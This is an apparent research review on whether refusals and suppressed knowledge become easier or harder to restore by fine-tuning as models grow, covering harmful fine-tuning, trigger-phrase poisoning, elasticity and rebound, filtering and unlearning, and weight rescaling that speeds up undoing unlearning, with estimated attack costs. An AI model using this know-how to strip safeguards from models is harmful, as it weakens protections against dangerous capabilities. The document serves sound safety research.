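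Some of that pattern reflects how fragile the smallest model is. It answered about a fifth of the requests before any edit and 45% after random edits of similar size. Random edits had no effect on the 8 and 14 billion parameter versions. Winninger considers the difficulty of measuring refusals the study's main problem and can't yet explain why the edits also lowered the largest model's general ability.

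Fine-tuning took Qwen3-32B to 0.86. The restoration cost is the minimum over all known methods, so when the cheapest method stops working, the cost rises only to that of the next cheapest. For Qwen3, that may mean a rise from almost nothing to the cost of a short fine-tuning run.

The pattern may not hold in other model families. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports success rates for a similar kind of edit on Llama models of 68% at 1 billion parameters, 59% at 3 billion and 85% at 8 billion. However, the number of attempts grew with the number of layers, so the edit was attempted most often on the largest model.

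Added defenses make little difference to how harmful models become when attacked. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses to three 8-billion-parameter models. Two of the seven cut the Llama models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the models still became harmful when attacked. Four others left the average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models.

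The seventh, TAR, lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A model defended with the version of TAR released by its developers still refused 38% of requests after the attack, instead of 10%. But even before the attack, it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

Because all these defended models are about the same size, the tests can't show whether defenses work better at larger scales. The Llama experiments with direct edits include defended models at three sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Against TAR, the edits succeeded 16%, 22% and 26% of the time as size rose. Against another defense, SEAM, they succeeded 38%, 41% and 73% of the time. The larger models again faced more attempts, so these results are weak evidence that vulnerability grows with size, but they don't suggest that defenses get stronger.

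### From doses to costs

The number of harmful examples varied across these studies. Bowen and colleagues used 25 to 100, Dombrowski and colleagues used 51, and Hossain and colleagues used 64 for their larger models but 1,350 in most of their main attacks. Bowen and colleagues also mixed in thousands of harmless examples, but that may matter little. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, success depended on the number of harmful examples, and raising the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

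Training two models on the same number of examples can bound the exponent $b$ from one side. Suppose Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both got 64 examples. The larger model then needed at most 64 to reach the smaller one's score of 0.81, so $b$, measured in examples, is zero or below at that level. But the larger model might have needed 60 examples or only 6. Since it is four times the size, 60 examples would give an exponent of about −0.05, and the attack would take nearly four times as much computation as on the smaller model. Six examples would give an exponent of about −1.7, and the attack would take less than half as much computation as on the smaller model.

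The size of the gap in scores doesn't settle this either. When Hossain and colleagues raised the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best score rose only from about 0.63 to 0.70. When scores rise that slowly, a difference of 0.05 between two models could be noise, or it could mean that one needs many times as many examples as the other.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) comes closest to measuring a threshold. It varied the number of examples used to make Llama models comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger word. Success leveled off after about 50 examples at both 1 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests an exponent near zero. With only two sizes and a rough estimate of each threshold, a twofold difference could easily have been missed, so any exponent from about −0.3 to 0.3 would fit. The experiment also planted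 a hidden trigger, and removing refusals in general may take a different number of examples.

Canale (2026) found the same gap in the literature in a recent review, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. The review lists Bowen and colleagues as the only source of a size trend for harmful fine-tuning or data poisoning, alongside four other studies that report no such trend. Canale also found no paper that directly measures how the effort needed to reach a safety target changes with model size.

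Canale then measured how much training it takes to correct unwanted behavior, the opposite of restoring it, in Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers barely changed with model size, with an exponent of −0.05, while the compute needed to correct risky dispositions that the models expressed grew with an exponent of 0.48. If compute is $6NT$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens, the exponents for tokens are about −1.05 and −0.52, so larger models needed much less data. This decrease slowed toward the top of the range, where the compute exponents approached 1 and the token exponents therefore approached zero.

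These results come from a pilot and concern different behaviors, so they can't replace the missing figure. But they show that researchers can measure such an exponent on open models of up to 72 billion parameters.

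## Why larger models might revert more easily

Even a precise scaling exponent would describe only the model sizes that researchers tested. Extrapolating it to larger models is safer if you know what causes the trend and whether that cause still applies at those sizes. There are two main possible causes. Models may tend to revert to the behavior they learned in pretraining, and this tendency may be stronger in larger models. Or larger models may learn everything, including harmful behavior, from fewer examples.

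### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed the first explanation, which they call elasticity, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. It relies on the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. A compressor saves space by giving likely symbols short codes. If a language model supplies the probabilities, a token with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, and training minimizes the average of this quantity. A model trained on several datasets therefore acts as a single compression scheme for all of them, and it saves the most space overall by suiting the largest one.

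Their theorem concerns a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, a small alignment dataset $D_2$ and a much smaller disturbance $D_3$, such as a few fine-tuning examples. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model fits the first two datasets. Then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". The disturbance worsens the fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If there is 10,000 times more pretraining data than alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast.

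Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, each representing a dataset. A spring's stiffness corresponds to the dataset's size, and its stretch corresponds to the change in how far the model's outputs are from that dataset. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both springs, so the softer one stretches further.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the model captures the statistics of text perfectly up to some depth, which increases with model size. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities of the texts in each one follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items have very large values, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues consider this last assumption the theory's main limitation. Finally, the proof assumes the model compresses all three datasets at once, whereas in practice fine-tuning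 comes after pretraining.

Even with these assumptions, the theorem gives a ratio, not a speed. In the proof's formulas, the fit to the alignment data changes at a rate proportional to $1/k$ when $k$ is large. With ten times as much pretraining data, alignment does ten times worse relative to pretraining, but the alignment fit changes only a tenth as fast. The formulas contain no term for model size, so they can't give a scaling exponent.

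The direction of the change is also in doubt. Ji and colleagues define their normalized measure as a constant minus the code length, so a rise should mean a better fit, yet they interpret it as a worse one. The theorem serves better as motivation for the experiments than as a basis for forecasts.

### What the elasticity experiments found

Ji and colleagues first tested whether models resist fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving each model at three points. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones (forward) and later versions on answers written by earlier ones (reverse). Reverse training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. This gap may exist partly because earlier versions write more predictable text. The gap showed no clear trend with model size, since it was wider for Llama 2 13B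 than for Llama 2 7B in only four of nine comparisons.

The second experiment is closer to restoring a suppressed behavior. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended lower. Ji and colleagues call this rebound, and they also found it with positive and negative film reviews.

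Rebound grew with model size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models' scores dropped faster at first and then declined more slowly. Rebound also grew with pretraining across versions of the small open model TinyLlama saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. On film reviews, the pretraining trend also held for versions saved after 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rebounded as well, but it was tested alone, so its rebound can't be compared with that of smaller models.

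These are fixed-dose comparisons, and a faster initial drop may partly reflect a higher starting score. When Ji and colleagues instead trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second, larger models again reverted more. A pull toward pretraining could explain this, because the pretrained model lies between the two extremes, but larger models could also be learning faster from whatever data comes second. Ji and colleagues leave open how elasticity relates to scaling laws, including whether it grows quantifiably with parameter count.

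Fragile weights could also explain the TinyLlama result. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more fragile. They added random noise of a fixed size to small models, and the noise did more damage the longer the models had been pretrained. Random noise doesn't push a model toward its pretrained behavior, so fragility alone could make safety training easier to disrupt.

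Springer and colleagues also warn that versions saved during a single training run differ in learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. This difference probably affects the TinyLlama comparison too. In their own tests of larger models, pretraining beyond 2.5 trillion tokens harmed the fine-tuned performance of a 1-billion-parameter model, but they found no such harm in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion.

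Some later evidence suggests that fine-tuning moves models back toward pretraining. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 harmless examples, choosing those that called for the largest changes to the weights. Its outputs ended up closer to the pretrained model's (a divergence of 0.51 against 0.68) and further from the original safety-trained model's than after training on examples that called for moderate changes. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. However, the weight changes pointed only modestly more toward the pretrained weights, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in the final layers and no effect in the middle ones. The researchers didn't test whether the effect grows with model size.

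### Rebound without a pull from pretraining

A model can rebound for reasons that have nothing to do with the amount of pretraining data. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive an equation that splits each change in a model's safety into a push from the new training data and a rebound that depends on the model's current state. In the simplest case, the rebound is proportional to

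$$-p\sum_i (q_i^+)^2 + (1-p)\sum_i (q_i^-)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives a safe answer. The model writes token $i$ next with probability $q_i^+$ if the answer will be safe and $q_i^-$ if it won't be. The sums are large when the model keeps using the same few words. A model that nearly always refuses, and always in the same phrases, should therefore lose its refusals fastest.

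Their experiments fit this. Models trained on repetitive refusals lost their safety faster than models trained on varied ones, even when both started equally safe and even when the later training data was harmless. Misaligned models also quickly returned to normal when trained on good answers.

Unlike Ji and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that suppressed behaviors returned quickly however long the earlier training had lasted. They tested only supervised fine-tuning with limited data, so neither result settles what happens after the much longer training that frontier models may get. If Huang and colleagues are right about the cause, though, the variety of the safety data could matter more than model size.

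### Learning everything from fewer examples

The rival to elasticity has support from experiments that involve no suppressed behavior. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) pretrained models on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on Python code for *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They measured how much extra code an untrained model of the same size would have needed to do as well, and called this the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When code was scarce, it followed

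$$D_T = c\,D_F^{0.18}\,N^{0.38}$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data and $c$ is a constant. Ten times the parameters had about the same effect on $D_T$ as 100 times the fine-tuning data. To keep $D_T$ fixed, $D_F$ can shrink roughly as $N^{-2.1}$. If restoring a suppressed behavior followed the same rule, even the compute needed would fall as models grew.

We can't assume that the −2.1 exponent holds for refusals. When Hernandez and colleagues included other programming languages in pretraining, the power on $D_F$ dropped to 0.096, which changes the exponent to about −4. Holding $D_T$ fixed is also not quite the same as holding performance fixed. Tan and colleagues' thresholds for Llama models suggest an exponent near zero, probably because even the small model needed so few examples.

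Larger models can also pick up new bad behavior more easily. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 corrupted examples to make models misjudge text containing a trigger phrase. The 3-billion-parameter model had more than twice the error rate of the 770-million-parameter model, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach a given error rate. But Bowen and colleagues describe a second experiment from the same work in which the 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than the smaller ones.

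More recently, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) shows that larger models need fewer trained parameters to get most of the possible improvement on a set of math word problems. Reinforcement learning raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters. A small update can still take a lot of data and compute to find, so this is evidence only about the size of the update needed.

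More pretraining data may have a similar effect to more parameters. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) explains theoretically how more data can reduce the number of examples needed for a new task. This explanation would also predict the TinyLlama trend.

Neither faster learning nor a stronger pull toward pretraining can fully explain how model size affects reversion. Bowen and colleagues cite a finding that deliberately planted deceptive behavior is harder to train out of larger models, although both should make it easier. *DETER*'s suppression during pretraining also became harder to undo as models grew.

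### A control that would separate the causes

Suppose researchers measured two costs at each model size: the tokens needed to restore an old behavior, $T_{\text{old}}$, and the tokens needed to teach an equally difficult new one, $T_{\text{new}}$. If each follows a power law, then

$$\frac{T_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{new}}} \propto N^{\,b_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{new}}}$$

General learning ability should lower both costs together and leave the ratio unchanged. If the pull toward pretraining grows with size, the ratio should fall. These invented figures show the difference:

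| Parameters | Tokens to teach the new behavior | Tokens to restore the old one, if only general learning improves | Tokens to restore the old one, if the pull also grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| 10 billion | 500,000 | 50,000 (10%) | 25,000 (5%) |
| 100 billion | 250,000 | 25,000 (10%) | 6,250 (2.5%) |

An experiment that measured only the old behavior would find a falling cost in both cases.

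No published study seems to have made this comparison across a range of model sizes. Bowen and colleagues found a steeper slope for harmful compliance than for two largely new behaviors, but the differences are within the margin of error and the behaviors were not matched for difficulty.

Matched controls are easier to build for facts than for behaviors. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught 576 invented facts to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Control copies of the model saw the same names and answers without the link between them. Zhou then trained every copy on thousands of other facts until the original facts had partly faded, and retrained every copy on the original facts.

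In all three of Zhou's runs, the model relearned facts it had once known faster than it learned unfamiliar ones. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates. Learning a wrong answer first gave no such advantage, so practice with the question alone doesn't explain the result. Zhou tested only one model size. If the saving stayed near 18% in much larger models, that would favor general learning ability as the explanation, while a growing saving would favor elasticity. Even a growing saving might not apply to deliberately suppressed behaviors, because these facts faded during unrelated training.

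Refusals are harder to match because researchers need a way to tell whether two behaviors are equally difficult. They could use Vergara-Browne and colleagues' program-length measure on a model that has neither learned nor suppressed either behavior. They would still have to check that the match holds at every model size.

### Why a fresh network is a poor comparison

In their artificial-grammar experiment, Luo and colleagues compared relearning with learning in a randomly initialized network, whose weights start as random numbers. Like the fresh networks in the chess experiments, this network lacks general ability as well as the behavior.

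In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French in well under 100 steps. When they reintroduced French at about that point, it recovered almost immediately. When they waited 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much training on French as a model that had only seen English.

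That English-only model still learned French faster than a random network did. The fine-tuned model would have seemed to retain some French if compared only with the random network, even though most of its advantage came from knowing English. The English-only model is therefore a better control, but the experiment doesn't compare model sizes.

### What far more post-training would do

In the elasticity theory, more post-training (all training after pretraining) makes alignment more resistant to change. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, a thousandfold increase in alignment data would cut that ratio to 10, and the pull toward pretrained behavior would be much weaker. Yet in the rebound experiments, models trained on more safe answers lost their safe behavior faster. Those experiments stopped at 10,000 safe answers, a tiny amount compared with the pretraining data,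 so they don't show what happens when the two amounts are similar.

Luo and colleagues' experiments suggest that very long post-training could eventually erase a behavior. Suppression is fast because successive updates push the weights in the same direction, so the distance moved grows as $\eta t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the number of steps. The underlying representations decay through random variation between updates, which partly cancels out, so the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$ for suppression and $1/\eta^2$ for erasure. For example, cutting the learning rate to a third makes suppression take three times as long and erasure nine times as long.

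The drift continued at the same pace when Luo and colleagues stopped penalizing outputs that were already very unlikely, so suppressing the behavior harder would not have erased it sooner. Pulling the weights toward zero sped up the erasure, while a strong enough pull toward their pretrained values prevented it. Keeping a model close to its pretrained weights may therefore preserve the behaviors that safety training hides.

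In the French experiment, 100 steps used about 0.1% as many tokens as pretraining, and 1,000 steps used about 1%. These shares are only a rough guide, because they depend on the learning rate and may be very different in a large model. Compliance with harmful requests is less likely to fade than French was, because it relies on abilities that a developer keeps training for legitimate uses.

If larger models revert more easily mainly because they are better at learning in general, more post-training could make restoration easier. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a model that had only been pretrained could need a program of megabytes or gigabytes to perform well, but that less than a kilobyte was enough after post-training. They studied ordinary tasks such as translation and mathematics, so the effect on suppressed behaviors is uncertain. Even if a behavior were completely erased, restoring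 it would be only about as hard as teaching it to an equally able model that never had it. If this explanation is right, teaching the behavior takes fewer and fewer examples as models grow.

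## When suppressed knowledge becomes harder to restore in larger models

Knowledge is the only kind of suppressed behavior that researchers have found to be clearly harder to restore in larger models. This happens when developers actively suppress the knowledge during pretraining. When they only filter the training documents, or use unlearning to remove the knowledge afterward, the difficulty of restoring it barely changes with model size.

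### Suppressing knowledge while a model learns

The best data come from *DETER*, which compares several methods on models of 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers used a classifier to rank web pages by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked pages until they had cut 20% of the training text.

For their own method, they also trained the model against some of the removed pages. An ordinary training step changes the weights to make a piece of text more likely. After every 50 such steps, they took one step that made medical text less likely. This added about 2% to pretraining compute. The model got only slightly worse at predicting general text, but its answers to biology questions worsened more.

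They compared this with filtering alone, with filtering individual medical tokens instead of whole pages, and with the unlearning method RMU, applied to the filtered model after pretraining. They then fine-tuned every model on papers from PubMed, a biomedical database, until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took and the scaling exponent from the smallest model to the largest.

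| Parameters | Page filtering | Token filtering | Page filtering, then RMU | Page filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |
| Exponent | −0.12 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.76 |

The exponent for suppression during pretraining is

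$$b = \frac{\ln(2.09/0.39)}{\ln(1030/113)} \approx 0.76$$

In this one family of models, the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore suppressed knowledge rises with model size, falls slightly or stays nearly flat, depending on when and how the researchers suppressed the knowledge. For page filtering and RMU, it fell by less than one step (about 0.04 million tokens) from the smallest model to the largest, which is too little to mean much. By contrast, undoing suppression that was applied during pretraining took about 10 steps in the smallest model and 51 in the largest.

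Even this rise is slower than the growth in pretraining tokens. The share of pretraining tokens needed to undo suppression fell from 0.017% to 0.010%, though unevenly, with shares of 0.010% and 0.015% at the two middle sizes. For page filtering alone, the share fell about twelvefold, from 0.006% to 0.0005%.

The absolute cost also remained tiny. Fine-tuning the largest model on 2.09 million tokens requires about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which take about half a minute and cost two cents on the $2-an-hour chip assumed earlier.

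### How far to trust the exponent

The exponent of 0.76 depends heavily on the middle of the three steps between neighboring model sizes. The exponents for those steps are 0.27, 1.44 and 0.41. The researchers pretrained each model only once, and the three repetitions behind each figure varied only the order of the fine-tuning data, so an unusual pretraining run at 521 million parameters could have produced much of this pattern.

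They also used weaker suppression on the largest model. To keep general performance comparable, they multiplied the size of each suppression step by 5 for the three smaller models and by 3 for the largest. Across the three smaller models, the exponent is 0.92. The weaker setting may therefore have made suppressed knowledge easier to restore in the largest model, although stronger suppression eventually stops helping and mostly damages general ability.

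The stricter target for larger models can't explain the rise in tokens needed, because the models with filtering alone had the same targets and showed no such rise. Undoing suppression took 3 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone in the smallest model and 20 times as many in the largest.

A second set of runs is somewhat reassuring. When the researchers began suppression 60% of the way through pretraining, undoing it took 0.47, 0.79 and 1.83 million tokens at the three smaller model sizes, a scaling exponent of 0.89. With AdamW, a different optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the number of tokens needed rose only from 0.53 to 0.64 million between the two smallest sizes, even though the larger model got stronger suppression. Switching to AdamW also doubled the number needed to undo page filtering in the smallest model, from 0.13 to 0.27 million, so changing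 the training method can matter more than a modest effect of model size.

Nobody knows why suppression worked better in the larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models separate medical knowledge from other knowledge earlier in pretraining, which would let suppression target it sooner without damaging much else. Their evidence is that at 521 million parameters, suppressing from the very start gave about 85% as much resistance as starting late. But the figure was 83% at 113 million parameters and 60% at 224 million, so it doesn't show a steady trend.

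### Predicting medical papers and answering medical questions

A bigger problem with these figures is that they measure how well a model predicts PubMed papers, not how much medicine it knows. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers to medical questions. They report this as extra error compared with the unfiltered model, so zero would mean full recovery.

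| 521-million-parameter model | Extra error before fine-tuning | Extra error on reaching the PubMed target |
|---|---|---|
| Page filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Page filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Page filtering with suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The model with page filtering reached the PubMed target without getting better at medical questions. It may have mostly learned the style and vocabulary of medical papers. All the fine-tuned models except the RMU model got worse at general questions, and the one with suppression declined the most. The token counts in the first table are too low for an attacker who needs correct medical answers and wants to keep the model's general ability.

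A stricter target could also change the trend. The researchers continued fine-tuning the two largest models well past the PubMed target, until the fine-tuning tokens equaled 0.08% of the pretraining total. The suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the models with page filtering alone, and the gap was wider at the largest size. But by the end they did no worse than the models with token filtering, and the two drew level sooner at 1,030 million parameters than at 521 million. Suppression's advantage over token filtering may grow with size on the PubMed test but shrink on medical questions.

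### Filtering in larger models

Rathi and Radford developed token filtering and tested it on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marks the medical tokens within each page. Training then either excludes those tokens from the loss or replaces them with a blank marker. Many ordinary pages contain a few medical sentences, and token filtering removes those while keeping the rest of the page.

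Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, measured by how much less compute an unfiltered model needed to match a filtered one on medical text. For the largest models, it needed about 7,000 times less compute when the filtering used blank markers, but only about 30 times less with page filtering. These figures measure how much the filtered model failed to learn, though, and an attacker doesn't have to repeat the missing pretraining to restore the knowledge.

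When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the share of pretraining compute needed to match the unfiltered baseline fell with model size for every method, and fastest for RMU, though the number of tokens could still have risen. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the blank-marker version took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU and about 9 times as many as undoing page filtering. The blank-marker version's advantage over page filtering was only about twofold in *DETER*'s largest model, so it varies a lot with the details of training.

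*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the largest models with published results on filtering and fine-tuning, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mentioned earlier. The researchers removed documents with terms related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents, and then trained the models on 550 billion tokens. The models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to such threats.

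The attack used about 3,000 times as many tokens as it took to undo page filtering in *DETER*'s largest model. This difference is not good evidence of a steep rise with model size, because the studies also differed in subject, filter, amount of pretraining and what they tested. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, while *DETER*'s filtered model reached its target without getting better at answering questions. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only one model size, and they list scaling trends as a topic that needs further study.

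Their results suggest that filtering comes closer to removing knowledge than later unlearning does. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which couldn't have taught them much about biological threats. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text, but didn't improve the filtered models' answers.

The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text could be harder to get than computing time. They used an existing research collection, which had cost more than $200,000 to make along with its test questions, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. If so, the number of tokens matters more to the attacker than the number of operations.

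Filtering has a limit that fine-tuning tests don't capture. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could make up for much of what it never learned. Filtering also seems not to work for dispositions. Models trained on data filtered for toxic text weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the reason is that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can pick up toxicity or a willingness to help with crimes without precise knowledge.

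Filters also make mistakes, and Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labeling errors made a good filter much less effective. They warn that the benefit of filtering could reverse at some model size, if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

### Unlearning after pretraining

*DETER* and Rathi and Radford both measured how the difficulty of undoing RMU changes with model size, but most other studies of unlearning at several sizes have not. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained models of 20 to 210 million parameters on invented biographies and on questions about some of the people in them. They then used unlearning to stop the models from answering questions about chosen people. This suppressed the answers more completely in the larger models, yet those models were better at filling in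 the same facts when given the start of a biography. Testing only with questions would have suggested that unlearning works better in larger models, even though more of the knowledge had survived in them.

Krishnan and colleagues also found that facts were harder to unlearn if they appeared more often in the training data, both in these small models and in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on real text. Developers usually train larger models on more data, which may repeat many facts more often. That could make unlearning shallower in larger models even if size itself had no effect.

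In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) found that whether suppressed knowledge becomes harder or easier to restore in larger models depends on the topic and the unlearning method. They unlearned facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. One method trained the models to give generic answers, and the other directly lowered the probability of the facts. They then measured the proportional increase in the number of facts the models gave when a question appeared to come from an authority, compared with a plain question.

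For Harry Potter, larger models leaked proportionally less, with correlations between size and leakage of −0.92 for generic answers and −0.96 for lowered probability. For senators, the correlations were +0.87 and −0.12. Each correlation is based on only four models from different families, so even one with a magnitude above 0.9 is weak evidence.

The result also depends on the measure. With the second method, the authority prompt raised recall of Harry Potter facts by 16 to 17 percentage points in all four models. The correlation of −0.96 arises because the larger models already recalled more in reply to plain questions, 16% compared with 4% for the smallest, so the same increase was proportionally smaller. Shah and colleagues tested prompts and did no fine-tuning, so neither measure shows how much fine-tuning would be needed to restore the knowledge.

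A trend measured with RMU may not hold for better unlearning methods. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) found that older methods mostly change the same parts of a model's internal representations that an attacker's fine-tuning changes back. In one 8-billion-parameter model, 33% to 41% of the analyzed changes from older methods fell in the 50 most prominent directions, compared with 34% of the attacker's changes. The paper's own method avoids those directions, and its share was about 6%.

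Sondej and colleagues tested a newer method for suppressing knowledge on three models of 8 to 15.7 billion parameters. After an attacker retrained each model, the probability of the unwanted answers was still below its original level, and the gap was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best older method. The models come from different families, and each was given the same number of passes through the attack data, so these results don't show how the difficulty of restoring knowledge changes with model size. But they show that developers may be able to make restoring it harder even after pretraining.

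### Missing information is no guarantee

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) proves that showing a released model contains no information about a dangerous subject is not enough by itself to certify that the model is hard to retrain. A certificate that worked would be useful because no one would have to try every attack.

The proof uses mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help you predict another. It measures this between the excluded data and the model's weights for filtering, and between the correct answers and the model's internal representations for unlearning. A certificate would use a value of zero to guarantee a minimum number of training steps to restore the knowledge.

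A model with a single weight, $a$, is enough to rule this out. Its input $X$ is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is the same as the input, and its output is $aX$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it always outputs zero and reveals nothing about the correct answer. The attacker then trains it to reduce the error

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

The slope of this error at $a = 0$ is −1. One training step of size 1 moves the weight to $0 - (-1) = 1$, which makes the model always right. Any guarantee that includes this model can therefore cover at most one step. The example also applies to filtering, because the developer could have trained the rest of a larger model on safe data and left this weight at zero.

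The model recovered so quickly because its input already contained everything the task required. A real model trained without any dangerous biology has still learned chemistry, ordinary biology and how to read a paper. The chess models showed the same problem in practice when they learned a withheld skill from very little data.

A small change to the example gives the opposite result. Suppose the output is $abX$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights, and the developer releases one of two models that contain no information about the answer. If the released model has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, one training step again restores the right answers. If both weights are zero, the slope is zero in every direction, so ordinary training never changes anything.

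The proof therefore shows that a guarantee also needs assumptions about how the attacker's training will proceed. It doesn't show that filtering or unlearning is useless, or that recovery is always fast. It also has no term for model size, so it doesn't show whether recovery gets harder or easier as models get larger.

Rescaling a model's weights raises a practical problem for all the measurements in this section. An attacker can multiply some weights and divide others so that the effects cancel and the model's outputs stay the same. The information in the model doesn't change either, but training can become much faster or slower. In one run with a very small model, rescaling cut the number of steps needed to undo unlearning from 280 to 25.

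The researchers then tried this rescaling on O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models, training them on questions about biological threats for 293 steps. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model reached 69% accuracy on the training questions and the filtered model reached 59%. After rescaling, the filtered model also reached 69%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered model did without rescaling. The researchers conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found was an artifact of how the weights were scaled.

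The results don't fully support that conclusion. On questions that weren't in the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. With three runs each, that gap could be due to chance or to knowledge the filtered model still lacked. An attacker could also rescale the unfiltered model to learn faster, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. *DETER*'s attackers tuned the learning rate but didn't try rescaling, so undoing its suppression could also take less training than they found, and nobody knows whether the reduction would be equal at every model size.

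## Whether trends in small models can be projected to large ones

*DETER*'s measurements stop at about 1 billion parameters, and those of Bowen and colleagues stop at 72 billion. Developers seldom publish the size of a frontier model, so take 3 trillion parameters as a stand-in. Extending either trend that far depends on three statistical premises:

- The trend is real and doesn't come from differences between model families.
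- It keeps the same form beyond the sizes that researchers measured.
- Parameter count is the right variable to plot it against.

Differences in how developers train frontier models could upset a forecast even if all three hold.

### Refusals at 3 trillion parameters

After five passes through the data, Bowen and colleagues' slope was 0.063 per unit of $\log N$. Going from 70 billion to 3 trillion parameters multiplies $N$ by about 43. The projected rise in the harmfulness score depends on which logarithm they used:

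$$0.063 \times \ln\frac{3000}{70} \approx 0.24 \qquad\qquad 0.063 \times \log_{10}\frac{3000}{70} \approx 0.10$$

They write "log" without giving the base. Natural logarithms are the convention in regression and the default in most statistical software, so 0.24 is the more likely figure. The standard error of the slope alone gives it a range of about 0.09 to 0.38.

The score can't exceed 1, so the linear trend can't continue indefinitely. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B already scored 0.93 after fine-tuning. They used a different attack from Bowen and colleagues, but if a line with Bowen and colleagues' slope started from that score, it would reach 1 at about 210 billion parameters with natural logarithms, or about 900 billion with base-10 logarithms.

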